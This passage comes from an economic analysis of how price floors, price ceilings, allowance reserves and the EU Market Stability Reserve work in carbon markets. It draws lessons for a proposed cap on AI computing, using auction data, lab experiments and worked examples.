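Bornstein and Bedi would give every allowance away, so the authority could not support the price by refusing to sell. A partly free scheme can have the same problem. If the authority gives away 850 of its 1,000 allowances and auctions 150, firms already have 130 more than they want at $1 million. Nobody bids at the auction, and the market price falls to the level at which firms would use all 850, which is close to zero.

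An auction floor therefore works only if the authority auctions at least as many allowances as the slump leaves unwanted. In the example, that number is 280, or 28% of the total. A deeper slump would require a larger share, and allowances banked in earlier years would raise it further.

California has a partial remedy, called consignment. Electric utilities and gas suppliers receive free allowances but must offer them at the state's auctions, where the reserve price applies, and they keep the proceeds. A compute authority could require the same for every free allowance. It would sell 720 allowances at $1 million each and distribute the $720 million to the AI companies. On average the companies would pay nothing, but each additional unit of computing would still cost them $1 million.

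A top-up charge would also work with free allocation. However, Bornstein and Bedi oppose a broad electricity tax on data centres partly because companies would relocate to avoid it, and they chose free allocation for the same reason. A charge that applies only when allowances are cheap would be lower on average than a permanent tax, but firms able to relocate could still object to it.

### Auctions at the floor

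RGGI's price was low from the start. Its auctions often cleared at or near the reserve price, the lowest price allowed, according to Resources' *The Next Big Thing in Carbon Markets*. Every auction from September 2010 to the end of 2012 cleared at the reserve price, which was between $1.86 and $1.93. In September 2011, firms bought only about 7.5 million of the 42 million allowances on offer.

California's record is more varied. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) runs the state's carbon market and holds joint auctions with Québec. CARB's *Summary of California-Quebec Joint Auction Settlement Prices and Results* (2025) lists eight joint auctions at which some current allowances went unsold, and each of these auctions cleared at the floor price.

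| Auction | Offered, millions | Sold, millions | Share sold | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 71.6 | 68.0 | 95% | $12.73 |
| May 2016 | 67.7 | 7.3 | 11% | $12.73 |
| August 2016 | 86.3 | 30.0 | 35% | $12.73 |
| November 2016 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 88% | $12.73 |
| February 2017 | 65.1 | 11.7 | 18% | $13.57 |
| May 2020 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 37% | $16.68 |
| August 2020 | 59.3 | 52.6 | 89% | $16.68 |
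| May 2025 | 51.1 | 43.9 | 86% | $25.87 |

California's price floor kept the auction price up in May 2016, but it did not protect the state's revenue. CARB sells the utilities' consigned allowances before the state's own, and 15.8 million of the consigned allowances went unsold, so the state sold none of its own current allowances. Plan A's dividend would have the same weakness, because a floor guarantees a minimum price for each permit sold but not the number sold.

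Doubts about a scheme's future can reduce demand at an auction as much as a recession can. *Money Left On The Table* (2025) argues that California's prices began to fall when traders suspected that new rules would be delayed and worried that legislators might not extend the programme. It estimates that the May 2025 auction raised $961 million less than it otherwise would have. That figure depends on a guess at what the price would have been without the uncertainty, but the recovery since then fits the explanation. The February 2026 auction sold every current allowance at the floor of $27.94, according to CARB's *California and Quebec release summary results from 46th joint cap-and-invest allowance auction* (2026). By August the price was $32.48 and the auction was the fifth in a row to sell out, which Jones (2026), in *California’s latest cap-and-invest auction reflects growing market confidence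 and progress towards linkage*, treats as a sign of growing confidence. The November auction also sold out, at about $32.88, according to KALW's *California's 'cap-and-invest' revenues may not help state meet transit, housing needs* (2026).

### Floors below the current price

In theory, these floors should have encouraged firms to bank more allowances, supporting prices even when the market was well above the floor. *The Effects of Seemingly Nonbinding Price Floors* (Salant, Shobe and Uler, 2023) tested this with 300 University of Maryland students, who traded imaginary grain for real money in groups of ten.

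Each round had two periods. Every student began with four units of grain, sold some to computerised buyers and stored the rest. In the second period, demand was high or low with equal probability. The students could bid for eight more units at an auction and then sell what they had. Any grain left after that was worthless. They played five rounds without a floor and then five more, in which most groups had one.

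Salant and colleagues compared two kinds of price floor. Under the hard floor, a special buyer would buy unlimited grain at the floor price in the second period. The soft floor was a reserve price in the auction. Without a floor, the predicted price was 152 in the first period and 92 in the second if demand was low. A floor of 128 was below the first-period price but could raise the second-period price if demand was low. A floor of 68 was below both prices and should have had no effect. The table shows the units stored per group.

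| Floor | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16.0 |
| Soft, 128 | 18 | 16.4 |
| Hard, 128 | 22 | 18.7 |
| Soft, 68 | 16 | 15.3 |
| Hard, 68 | 16 | 13.9 |

The hard floor of 128 increased storage, and so the first-period price, by a little under half the predicted amount. The evidence is moderate. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the floor had no effect) was 0.056 in a simple rank test and 0.018 in a regression. Neither the soft floor nor the two low floors had a statistically significant effect.

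One possible reason is that students bid badly at the reserve-price auctions. When demand was low they should have bought nothing, but they bought about five units on average at 128 each and then sold at around 107. Anyone who expected such purchases would also have expected more grain on the market and stored less. A 2023 follow-up with 60 more students tested this by replacing the reserve price with a buy-back limited to eight units, but storage still did not rise. An earlier experiment by Holt and Shobe did find that raising a reserve price lifted the market price from below, in sessions of 30 periods with a shrinking supply of allowances.

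Each student in the soft-floor sessions took part in at most three low-demand auctions with a reserve price, and a professional trader would have more practice. Even so, a compute authority that relies on a reserve price should not count on it to raise prices in advance. The earlier calculation of how a collar moves the forward price assumed that buyers fully anticipate both bounds.

### Whether a floor is a tax

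Critics call a price floor a tax in disguise. When demand is weak, the government in effect sets the price, and firms pay it on every allowance they buy at auction. A government without the votes for a compute tax could get much of the same revenue from a floor.

Defenders reply that any seller may refuse to sell below a stated price, and that the buyer receives something valuable. A California appeals court accepted a similar argument in April 2017, when it rejected a claim that the state's auctions as a whole were an unlawful tax. It reasoned that firms bought allowances voluntarily and received a valuable asset they could trade. The February auction had sold only 18% of its allowances, but the next one, in May, sold out at $13.80, so the lawsuit had probably been keeping some buyers away.

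The ruling is less convincing as economics. The government is not an ordinary seller, because it forbids computing without an allowance and is the only source of new ones. While the floor sets the price, a firm deciding whether to compute a little more faces the same cost as under a tax at that rate. It would also face that cost under a buy-back, but there the government pays firms, and nobody would call that a tax. Much of the dispute is therefore about who keeps the money, and consignment can settle that by returning it to the firms.

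A floor also differs from a tax when demand is strong, because the price can rise above the floor and the cap then limits the total. Like the collar in the worked example, a floor guarantees laboratories some return on more efficient software. Salant and colleagues cite an experiment by Cason, Stranlund and de Vries in which a hard floor increased investment in making emissions cuts cheaper.

### Loose caps and unsold allowances

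A cap of 1,000 allowances does not restrict firms that want only 880. The price floor reduces their use to 720, so computing falls even though the cap is too loose. Whether that reduction lasts depends on what the authority does with the 280 unsold allowances.

Suppose demand recovers in 2031, the authority issues another 1,000 allowances, and firms buy everything on offer at a price above the floor. Without banking, the two years compare as follows.

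| Rule | Used in 2030 | Used in 2031 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 880 | 1,000 | 1,880 |
| Floor, unsold allowances cancelled | 720 | 1,000 | 1,720 |
| Floor, unsold allowances resold | 720 | 1,280 | 2,000 |

Cancelling the unsold allowances cuts the two-year total by 160. Reselling them raises it by 120, because without a floor the 120 allowances that firms did not need in 2030 would have expired. If the rules allowed banking, firms could have saved those 120, and the total without a floor would also have been 2,000. A floor with resale would then change only the timing, which could still be harmful because it moves computing from a slack year into a boom.

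Banking also limits what cancellation can achieve. Firms that foresee the recovery will buy allowances at $1 million in 2030 and save them for 2031, which leaves fewer for the authority to cancel.

California's rules mostly lead to the resale of unsold allowances. Under CARB's *Guidance on Treatment of Unsold Allowances Following an Undersubscribed Auction* (2021), the state's unsold allowances can return to auction after two consecutive auctions have cleared above the floor. They can add at most 25% to the California allowances on offer, and any that remain unsold for more than 24 months move to a reserve from which CARB can sell them at higher prices. Consigned allowances return at every auction until they sell.

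About 118 million state-owned allowances went unsold in the five weak auctions of 2016 and early 2017. CARB later sold 80 million of them, moved 37 million to the reserve and retired 1.2 million. The retirements accounted for emissions linked to a regional electricity market, so even they did not make the cap stricter. Wyman and Brisson (2018) criticised the 25% limit for slowing the return of allowances to the market. But the limit was too lenient to tighten the cap, because two-thirds of the unsold allowances were eventually sold.

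A compute scheme would avoid this with a rule that cancels unsold allowances as soon as the auction closes. If the authority stores them instead, officials in 2031 will have 280 allowances that firms are eager to buy, and each one they cancel will cost the government more than $1 million in revenue.

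## Price ceilings and allowance reserves

An authority that kept its 280 unsold allowances from 2030 could sell them when demand recovers. Suppose demand in 2031 is double its normal level, and that the floor of 0.005 in the worked example represents $1 million. Firms would then want 1,250 allowances at $2 million each, but the cap provides only 1,000, and competition for them would push the price to $4.25 million. To hold the price at $2 million, the authority would have to supply another 250 allowances.

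### How the two kinds of ceiling work

With a hard ceiling, the authority sells all 250 allowances at $2 million each, so no firm pays a competitor more than that.

A soft ceiling has only a limited reserve, for instance 125 allowances (one per firm in the worked example). If demand doubles, the reserve runs out and the price settles at $2.9 million (the 0.0147 calculated earlier), 47% above the $2 million trigger. The table shows the number of allowances used at different levels of demand and the price of each.

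| Demand | No ceiling | Reserve of 125 | Hard ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 at $1.1m | 1,000 at $1.1m | 1,000 at $1.1m |
| 1.5 times normal | 1,000 at $2.7m | 1,083 at $2.0m | 1,083 at $2.0m |
| Double | 1,000 at $4.3m | 1,125 at $2.9m | 1,250 at $2.0m |
| Triple | 1,000 at $7.4m | 1,125 at $5.4m | 1,531 at $2.0m |

The reserve holds the price at the trigger only while demand is between 1.28 and 1.62 times its normal level. Above that range, the reserve still lowers the price but can't keep it from rising past the trigger. In the model, a reserve of R allowances per firm lasts until the demand multiplier θ reaches 0.02 × (8 + R)². To cover a tripling of demand, R would have to be 4.25, or 53% of the cap.

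### Where the extra allowances come from

The authority can take the reserve from inside the cap, borrow it from a later year's cap, or create it on top of the cap. This choice determines how much computing the scheme eventually permits.

Taking the reserve from inside a single year's cap achieves very little. If the authority sets aside 125 of its 1,000 allowances, firms start with only 875. Even at normal demand, the price then rises to the $2 million trigger, and the authority sells 9 allowances from the reserve. If demand doubles, it sells all 125, which brings the total supply back to 1,000, and the price is $4.25 million, the same as without a reserve. A reserve taken from inside the cap helps only if the authority fills it in slack years, for example by storing the 280 unsold allowances from 2030.

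Borrowing moves the shortage to a later year. The authority issues 1,125 allowances in 2031 and 875 in 2032. If demand returns to normal in 2032, the smaller cap leads to a price of about $2.1 million, so the authority must borrow a few more allowances from 2033. If the boom continues, the price in 2032 reaches $6.2 million, and the authority must choose between borrowing many more and abandoning the ceiling. Borrowing also brings computing forward, which is undesirable if the cap exists to give safety research time to catch up.

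Allowances created on top of the cap give firms immediate relief without reducing later supply, and they raise the two-year total from 2,000 to 2,125. RGGI adds allowances this way. JD Supra's *Sold-Out RGGI Auction Triggers Cost Containment Reserve (Which Sells Out, Too)* describes RGGI's Cost Containment Reserve as a fixed supply separate from the annual carbon budget, so the states' effective limit on emissions in a year of high prices is the cap plus the reserve.

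### Penalties that act as ceilings

A penalty that clears a firm's debt also limits the price, even if nobody intended it as a ceiling. Suppose the authority operates the reserve of 125 allowances, which sets a soft ceiling at $2 million, and charges such a penalty of $3 million per missing allowance. At double demand the penalty makes no difference, because an allowance costs slightly less than $3 million. At triple demand the penalty acts as a hard ceiling, holding the price at $3 million instead of $5.4 million. Firms then use 1,369 allowances' worth of computing and pay the penalty on 244 of them.

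Weak enforcement lowers this hidden ceiling further. If auditors find only half of the shortfalls, the expected penalty is $1.5 million, and firms would start to cheat before the authority sold any allowances from its reserve.

A penalty payable in allowances avoids the problem because its cost rises with the allowance price. Under RGGI, a power plant forfeits three allowances for every ton it fails to cover. Requiring firms to make up the shortfall the following year also helps, though it lets them borrow from that year's supply at an interest rate equal to the penalty. Bornstein and Bedi set no rate for their penalty and do not say whether paying it would cancel the shortfall, so readers cannot tell whether their scheme has a price ceiling.

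### RGGI's reserve since 2014

RGGI, which has the longest record of reserve sales, sells reserve allowances in its ordinary quarterly auctions. The auctioneer first works out the price at which bids would use up the normal supply. If this price is above the trigger price, the auctioneer adds reserve allowances until the price falls to the trigger or the year's reserve runs out. Every winning bidder then pays the same final price.

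| Auction | Trigger | Final price | Reserve allowances sold, millions | Share of the year's cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | $4.00 | $4.00 | 5.0 | 5% |
| September 2015 | $6.00 | $6.02 | 10.0 | 11% |
| December 2021 | $13.00 | $13.00 | 3.9 | about 3% |
| December 2023 | $14.88 | $14.88 | 5.6 | about 5% |
| March 2024 | $15.92 | $16.00 | 8.4 | 10% |
| March 2025 | $17.03 | $19.76 | 8.1 | 10% |
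| March 2026 | $18.22 | $24.99 | 7.9 | 10% |

Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* describes a reserve limited to 5 million allowances in the first year and 10 million in each year after that. The 2014 and 2015 sales reached those limits. In December 2021 and December 2023, the reserve held more allowances than buyers needed, so the price settled exactly at the trigger. Each year since 2023, the first auction has emptied the reserve, and the gap between the final price and the trigger has widened from 8 cents to $2.73 and then to $6.77.

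The shares in the table understate the 2024 and 2025 releases. From 2021 to 2025 the states lowered their cap each year to absorb a surplus of 95.5 million old allowances, and in 2024 this adjustment removed nearly 14.7 million, according to Potomac Economics' *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Because the states did not shrink the reserve in proportion, the releases were about 12% of the adjusted caps. The 2024 release added back more than half as many allowances as that year's adjustment had removed. Acadia Center, an environmental group, had objected to this kind of effect in *RGGI auction sets new highs, demonstrates need for climate and justice reforms*, after the 2021 sale added allowances to a market that already had too many. It called for a higher trigger in *RGGI 63rd Auction* because a safeguard meant for extraordinary circumstances had opened at two auctions in a row.

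In March 2026, bidders asked for 3.3 times the 18.2 million allowances initially on offer, according to RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report* (2026). The whole reserve sold at that auction for $24.99 per allowance, the same price as the other allowances. The trigger price of $18.22 determined only when the reserve could be released, not what buyers paid. The June auction had no reserve and cleared at $35.00, with bids as high as $200 (RGGI, 2026). The September auction cleared at $37.65, and on 16 September the market price was $39.99, according to S&P Global's *ET Highlights* (2026). That market price was 2.2 times the trigger.

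The rise was partly due to Virginia's return to the programme in July. Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update* (2026) reports that traders expected the state's power plants to need more allowances than the state would supply in the second half of the year. Xpansiv, which runs trading platforms for environmental commodities, also reports that prices dropped to $37 in May when RGGI announced that it was monitoring the market. They then climbed to about $45 because traders assumed that the states could do little to hold down 2026 prices. It was public knowledge that the reserve was empty, and this may have encouraged buyers to bid higher.

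Banking also limits what a reserve of this size can do. Firms and investors held 160 million RGGI allowances at the end of September 2025, about two years' supply, according to Potomac Economics' *Report on the Secondary Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances* (2025). They save allowances because they expect them to be scarce later, and releasing 8 million does little to change that expectation. A compute authority that forbids banking could hold down its allowance price with a smaller reserve, since the reserve would have to meet only one year's demand.

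The states will enlarge the reserve in 2027. DEC and NYSERDA, New York's environmental and energy agencies, describe two tiers of about 11.75 million allowances each, with triggers of $19.50 and $29.25 that rise by 7% a year. Together the tiers equal 34% of the 2027 cap of 69.8 million. If the price is still near $38 at the first auction of 2027, bids will exceed both triggers. The agencies expect the cap in 2037 to be about 89% below its 2024 level. Unless the states shrink the tiers, the reserve will by then be more than twice as large as the cap.

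When RGGI announced the new design in July 2025, traders seem to have expected calmer prices. Potomac Economics reports that implied volatility, a measure of expected price swings calculated from option prices, dropped from 61% to 44%. At 44%, traders in effect saw a two-in-three chance that the price a year later would be within 44% of what they expected. The September 2026 auction price was 69% higher than the $22.25 of a year earlier. This shows that announcing the second tier was not enough to keep prices calm, but not that the tier will fail, because it was still months away from taking effect.

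### Reserves in New Zealand, Washington and California

New Zealand's reserve ran out in both 2021 and 2022. For 2021, the government set aside 7 million units, equal to more than a third of the 19 million it planned to auction that year, to be released if the auction price reached NZ$50. The September auction sold the whole reserve and still cleared at NZ$53.85. The government raised the trigger price to NZ$70 for 2022, but buyers had bought all of that year's reserve by the end of June.

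Washington State had better results in 2023, the first year of its market. The state sets aside reserve allowances from within its caps and sells them in separate auctions at fixed prices, starting at $51.90. After ordinary auctions cleared above that level in May and August, it sold about 1 million reserve allowances in August and about 5 million in November, together nearly a tenth of the year's cap. The ordinary auction in December cleared at $51.89. This fall in price right after a large release is consistent with a working soft ceiling, but the reserve's effect cannot be separated from that of other news on the basis of one episode.

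California has two reserve tiers and, above them, a hard ceiling at which it promises to sell unlimited allowances. In 2021 the three prices were $41.40, $53.20 and $65.00, and they rise each year by 5% plus inflation. The August 2026 auction price of $32.48 was below the 2021 price of the first tier. The hard ceiling is therefore untested, and the evidence from carbon reserves so far comes from soft ceilings.

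### When sellers hold out for the reserve price

The theory of a soft ceiling assumes that firms look ahead. If they know enough allowances will be on sale for $2 million in December, they should refuse to pay more in June. Perkis, Cason and Tyner (2012), in *An Experimental Investigation of Hard and Soft Price Ceilings*, tested this with 128 Purdue University students in 16 sessions of eight. Each student ran a firm that had to cover 10 units of pollution, either by cutting it at a rising cost or by holding permits. The instructions called the permits coupons and did not mention the environment.

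In most sessions the students received 20 permits for a first round of trading and another 20 for a second. The first-round price should have been 123 if traders ignored the second batch and 85 if they anticipated it. Under the soft ceiling, nobody could trade the second batch for less than 85. For comparison, some groups traded without this minimum, some received all 40 permits at once, and one group had a hard ceiling of 85. The table gives average prices in the last five of the 12 paid periods.

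| Design | First-round price |
|---|---|
| All 40 permits at once | 76.3 |
| Two batches, no minimum price | 91.5 |
| Soft ceiling (two batches, minimum of 85) | 103.0 |
| Hard ceiling at 85 | 84.6 |

The soft ceiling left the price 21% above its target, even though the reserve was large enough to bring it down to that level. The price differed significantly from 85 (p = 0.03), but in the same two batches without a minimum price it did not. Permit sellers made 1.31 times the gains they would have made in an efficient market, while buyers made only half of theirs.

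Perkis and his co-authors suspect that students who had received permits for free held out for higher prices because they knew the later permits could not undercut 85. If so, the risk is greatest in a scheme with free allocation, such as the one Bornstein and Bedi propose. However, the reserve made up half of all permits, far more than in any real scheme, and the students received it free instead of buying it from a regulator. The experiment had only one hard-ceiling session, so it confirms that such a ceiling can work but provides little evidence of how reliably.

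By contrast, RGGI's auctions of December 2021 and December 2023 cleared exactly at the trigger price. RGGI's design probably helped, because the reserve is sold in the same auction as the ordinary supply and bidders do not have to guess the result of a later sale. A compute authority that wants a soft ceiling should copy this feature, which requires it to auction a good part of its allowances.

### Buying at the ceiling to lower the price

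*Unintended Consequences of Price Controls* (Stocking, 2010) showed that when allowances are always for sale at the ceiling price, firms could profit by buying them there even if the market price is well below it. The extra allowances stay in the market permanently, which lowers the price of all the others.

His simplest example is a carbon market with 5 billion allowances, a market price of $20 and a ceiling of $30. Firms would use 5.1 billion allowances if allowances were free. Firms acting honestly pay $100 billion for the 5 billion. If they first buy 0.1 billion at the ceiling for $3 billion, there are enough allowances to cover all their emissions, and the price of the remaining 5 billion falls to zero. Taxpayers lose nearly all the revenue, and emissions are as high as they would be without a scheme.

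A single firm bears the whole cost of its purchases at the ceiling but shares the benefit with everyone else who buys allowances. It gains only if it is large enough. Stocking derives the smallest share of total demand that a firm, or a group of firms acting together, needs for a small purchase to pay off:

s = |ε| (P − p) / (p (1 − |ε_d|))

Here P is the ceiling price and p is the market price. The elasticity ε is the percentage change in total demand for allowances when their price rises by 1%, and ε_d is the same figure for the buying firms. With ε = −0.12, ε_d = −0.10 and a ceiling of $30, the minimum share is about 3% at a market price of $24 and 13% at $15. Three American companies each accounted for more than 5% of national emissions at the time.

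In the worked example at normal demand, the elasticity is −0.18, the ceiling is 0.010 and the market price is 0.0056, so the minimum share is about 17%. A compute market with five or six main buyers could easily include a firm of that size. Such a firm would not need an illegal secret agreement with the other buyers.

Two features of a compute market would discourage buyers from manipulating a hard ceiling. First, a laboratory in a race would be paying to make computing cheaper for its rivals, and in Stocking's model the firms that stay out gain more than those that take part. Second, a lower price benefits only net buyers, so a laboratory that receives most of its allowances free would save little. Free allocation therefore reduces the incentive to manipulate a hard ceiling, though it makes sellers hold out under a soft one.

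False alarms can do the same damage even when no firm acts strategically. In Stocking's second example, news of higher costs suggests a price of $38, so firms buy 0.1 billion allowances at the $30 ceiling. When the news proves wrong, the extra allowances remain, and the price falls to zero instead of returning to $20. Expectations about AI can shift greatly when a single model is announced, so a compute authority with no limit on sales at its ceiling price could sell many allowances because of a rumour.

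A limited reserve is vulnerable to a speculative attack, in which traders who expect it to run out buy all of it at the trigger price and sell later for more. RGGI's single auction price makes this less attractive, because buyers of reserve allowances in March 2026 had to pay $24.99 rather than the trigger price of $18.22. They could still have made a large profit by September, but they risked a loss. RGGI's market monitor found no material evidence of collusion or manipulation in the March auction.

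Stocking suggests several remedies without analysing them in detail. The authority could set the ceiling at two to ten times the expected price, limit how many allowances each firm may buy from it, restrict the banking or resale of those allowances, or sell them only when the market price is close to the ceiling. RGGI's interim price already serves as a test of whether the market is tight enough. The authority could also buy allowances back when the price falls. Keeping the conditions of sale vague is a poor alternative. Stocking notes that in the 1960s the US government held gold to restrain its price but never said when it would sell, and that observers blame this uncertainty for speeding up the price's rise.

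### Replacing the extra allowances

A carbon authority that sells allowances above its cap can try to offset the extra emissions with the revenue. A 2017 California law, Assembly Bill 398, requires the state to use the revenue from allowances sold at its hard price ceiling to fund emission cuts that would not otherwise happen, with at least one ton cut for each extra ton sold. This works if cuts are available outside the cap for less than the ceiling price, and if a ton avoided there has the same benefit as a ton avoided by a Californian refinery. The second condition holds for carbon dioxide because the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere.

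In the compute example, the authority earns $500 million from selling 250 allowances at the ceiling. It cannot use this money to buy allowances from covered firms in the same year, because that would push the price back above $2 million and force it to sell more. It could wait for a slack year like 2030, when 280 allowances go unsold at the floor, and cancel one of these for each allowance it had sold at the ceiling. Such a rule would return total computing to the planned amount over several years, and its only cost to the authority would be lost revenue from later sales. If no slack year came, the extra allowances would not be offset.

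Whether later restraint makes up for earlier computing depends on the harm. Where the concern is energy use, it largely does. Bornstein and Bedi use a figure of 0.81 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so an extra allowance of one megawatt for a year causes about 3,550 tons of emissions. At RGGI's September price of about $40 a ton, the authority could buy and cancel enough carbon allowances to match this for about $142,000. (In RGGI's own states no such purchase would be necessary, because power plants there already need an allowance for each ton.)

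If a scheme counts installed chips, the authority could offset extra permits by later buying an equal amount of capacity and scrapping it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats Plan A's permits as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots combined with a universal basic income, and observes that owners would find the charge harder to evade because they must pay before they build. Each extra permit therefore corresponds to a machine that inspectors can find. An H100 is worth about $30,000 by Bornstein and Bedi's figures, so retiring a million of them could cost $30 billion, and the ceiling price of a permit would have to be close to the value of a chip. Older chips would be cheaper per unit of capacity, but their owners might have scrapped them anyway because of their low value.

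Scrapping a chip does not undo the work it has already done. If extra allowances let a laboratory train a dangerous model, the authority can order the laboratory to delete it, but cannot rule out that copies exist or that someone has used the model's outputs to train another. The researchers also keep what they learned. Christoph's idea of spending auction revenue on evaluation and audits might make such a model less likely to cause harm, but restraint by other firms would not undo the training run. For high-stakes training, the authority should sell only allowances it has set aside from within the cap, and keep a separate limit on individual runs.

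## Adjustment bands that add or withdraw allowances

With an adjustment band based on unused allowances, the authority changes supply by a fixed rule, and only when their number leaves a chosen range. Unlike a price ceiling, the band does not commit the authority to any price. The main example is the EU's Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019 after a glut of allowances had depressed the carbon price for years.

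### How the EU's reserve works

Once a year the European Commission calculates the surplus, officially the "total number of allowances in circulation". It adds up the allowances issued since 2008 and the international credits that firms could once use, then subtracts emissions over the same period and a small number of cancelled allowances. It does not count allowances in the reserve. The Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) puts supply at 20.59 billion and demand at 19.57 billion, which leaves a surplus of about 1,023 million. Because the surplus is a small difference between two large totals, a 1% error in the emissions record would change it by 196 million allowances.

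The surplus on 31 December determines what happens to auctions over twelve months from the following September:

- Above 1,096 million, the reserve takes in 24% of the surplus.
- Between 833 million and 1,096 million, it takes in everything above 833 million.
- Between 400 million and 833 million, supply stays as planned.
- Below 400 million, governments auction an extra 100 million allowances from the reserve.

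The EU aims to keep some surplus because power companies sell electricity years ahead and hold allowances to cover those sales. At a surplus of 1,096 million, the first two rules both withhold 263 million allowances, so the amount withheld does not jump at that boundary. Before a 2023 revision added the middle range, the amount withheld jumped from zero to 200 million when the surplus passed 833 million.

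Suppose the surplus is 1,200 million allowances. The reserve takes in 24%, or 288 million, and governments auction 24 million fewer allowances each month from September to August. On 1 January each year, the EU cancels any allowances in the reserve above 400 million. The reserve already holds 400 million, so the EU would cancel 96 million of the withheld allowances in the first January and the other 192 million a year later. Such cancellations have removed more than 3 billion allowances since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*.

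A surplus of 1,148 million allowances at the end of 2024 led to a withdrawal of 275.5 million. A year later the surplus was below 1,096 million for the first time, so the second rule applied and the withdrawal dropped to 190.5 million.

These amounts depend heavily on what the Commission counts. *EU ETS review impact on the market balance* (2026), by the climate think tank Sandbag, puts the total surplus at 1,902 million allowances at the start of 2026. That total includes the reserve itself, 486 million allowances set aside for new entrants, and some smaller stocks outside the market. Sandbag counts only 874 million allowances in circulation. The EU's rules would withhold 456 million allowances if applied to the total surplus, but 41 million if applied only to allowances in circulation.

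### The delay between counting and acting

The Commission published the surplus for 31 December 2025 on 29 May 2026, and the resulting withdrawals run from September 2026 to August 2027, 8 to 20 months after the date to which the surplus refers. A slump that began in January 2026 would first appear in the surplus for the end of that year and would not affect auctions until September 2027.

The delay can also make the reserve withdraw too much. Suppose the surplus is 1,200 million at the end of 2030, the reserve has no earlier withdrawals to complete, and new supply would otherwise match emissions. The reserve starts withdrawing 288 million in September 2031. By the end of 2031 it has withdrawn only 96 million, so the next count is 1,104 million, which triggers a further withdrawal of 265 million. By the end of 2032 the surplus is 824 million, below the level at which withdrawals should stop,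 but two-thirds of the second withdrawal is still to come. The surplus ends up at 647 million, 186 million below the level the rules seem designed to reach.

The remedy is to subtract withdrawals already scheduled from the count before calculating the next withdrawal. The second count would then be 912 million, the second withdrawal would be 79 million, and the surplus would settle at 833 million.

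The EU's second carbon market, for buildings and road transport, is due to open in 2028. Its reserve will also have a price trigger, and in April a committee of the European Parliament (2026) asked for a shorter delay between the trigger and the release of allowances. The final rules also address sudden jumps by increasing releases gradually once the number of allowances in circulation falls below 260 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026).

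### The reforms of 2026

The EU is changing the main reserve in two steps. The first began in April 2026, when the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances so that the reserve would have more to release in the 2030s. The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026) reports that national governments wanted to suspend cancellation until the end of 2030 and then cancel only allowances above 800 million. Parliament preferred to keep cancellation and raise the threshold to 650 million. On 20 October the two sides agreed on a threshold of 700 million. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, which left only formal adoption by the governments, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*.

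If the governments adopt the change before 1 January 2027, about 247 million allowances that the old rule would have cancelled that day will stay in the reserve. The reserve will then hold about 647 million and take in another 127 million by August, so cancellation could resume in January 2028.

The second step is a July 2026 proposal, which EU leaders hope to agree on by the end of March 2027. *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026), from the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum for governments with carbon markets, describes the main changes. From 2028, the intake rate would fall to 12%, and the upper boundary would be 947 million allowances to avoid a jump in intake. Releases would increase gradually as the surplus fell from 400 million to 300 million. The table compares the two sets of rules, in millions of allowances.

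| Surplus | Current rules | Proposed rules for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | Withhold 288 | Withhold 144 |
| 1,023 | Withhold 190 | Withhold 123 |
| 900 | Withhold 67 | Withhold 67 |
| 600 | No change | No change |
| 350 | Release 100 | Release 50 |
| 250 | Release 100 | Release 100 |

The Commission would also correct the count for allowances that airlines used between 2012 and 2023, which would reduce the surplus by about 173 million, from 1,023 million to 850 million. The withdrawal would then shrink from 123 million to about 17 million. At that level of surplus, the correction affects the withdrawal more than the change in the intake rate does.

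From 2029, the boundaries and the maximum release would shrink by 4% a year to match the shrinking market. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) says that the intake rate should be lower because the 24% rate has served its purpose, and that the release should be gradual because prices could spike near the lower boundary.

*Out of balance* (Graichen, Gores and colleagues, 2026), an assessment from Germany's Öko-Institut, welcomes the gradual release but objects that the cap would shrink much faster than 4% a year. When the reserve opened in 2019, the annual cap was about 125% above the upper threshold. By 2040 it would be about 40% below the threshold, so firms could hold more than a year's supply of allowances before the reserve withdrew any. The assessment projects a surplus in 2040 of about 120% of that year's cap.

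Graichen and colleagues also found that keeping the 24% rate would make little difference to this outcome, because the projected surplus is mostly in the range where the reserve withdraws everything above a fixed level, whatever the rate. Their projection assumes that cancellation ends completely, so the October deal should leave somewhat fewer allowances available than they expected.

### When cutting emissions changes the total

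Under a fixed cap, closing a coal plant does not reduce total emissions, because other firms can use the allowances it no longer needs. Economists call this the waterbed effect. Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, showed that a reserve with cancellation weakens this effect, because the unused allowances enlarge the surplus, the reserve withdraws part of that surplus, and the EU cancels the withdrawn allowances.

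If the reserve takes in 24% of the surplus each year, and the surplus stays large, the share of one extra unused allowance that disappears after n withdrawals is

1 − 0.76ⁿ

ignoring the delay. This is 24% after one withdrawal, 42% after two and 75% after five. An early closure can therefore reduce total emissions by most of the amount it saves. The effect is temporary, because once the surplus falls below the threshold, withdrawals stop and other firms can use every allowance that a later closure sets free.

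The middle range, which the EU added after Perino wrote, makes the effect less regular. With a surplus between 833 million and 1,096 million, one extra unused allowance makes the reserve withhold one more allowance instead of 0.24. Raising the cancellation threshold to 700 million weakens the effect again, because an allowance that stays in the reserve can return to the market in the 2030s. The closure would then have postponed some emissions rather than preventing them.

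*An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox* (Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl, 2021) explains how reductions that governments announce in advance can even increase total emissions. Suppose a government announces that it will close its coal plants in 2040. Firms expect allowances to be cheaper then, so they have less reason to save them. They sell some of their saved allowances, the current price falls, and emissions rise. If firms use 50 million more allowances this year, the surplus is 50 million smaller, and at a 24% intake the reserve withholds 12 million fewer at the first count alone. When the plants finally close, the reserve may no longer be withdrawing allowances, in which case it does not make up the difference.

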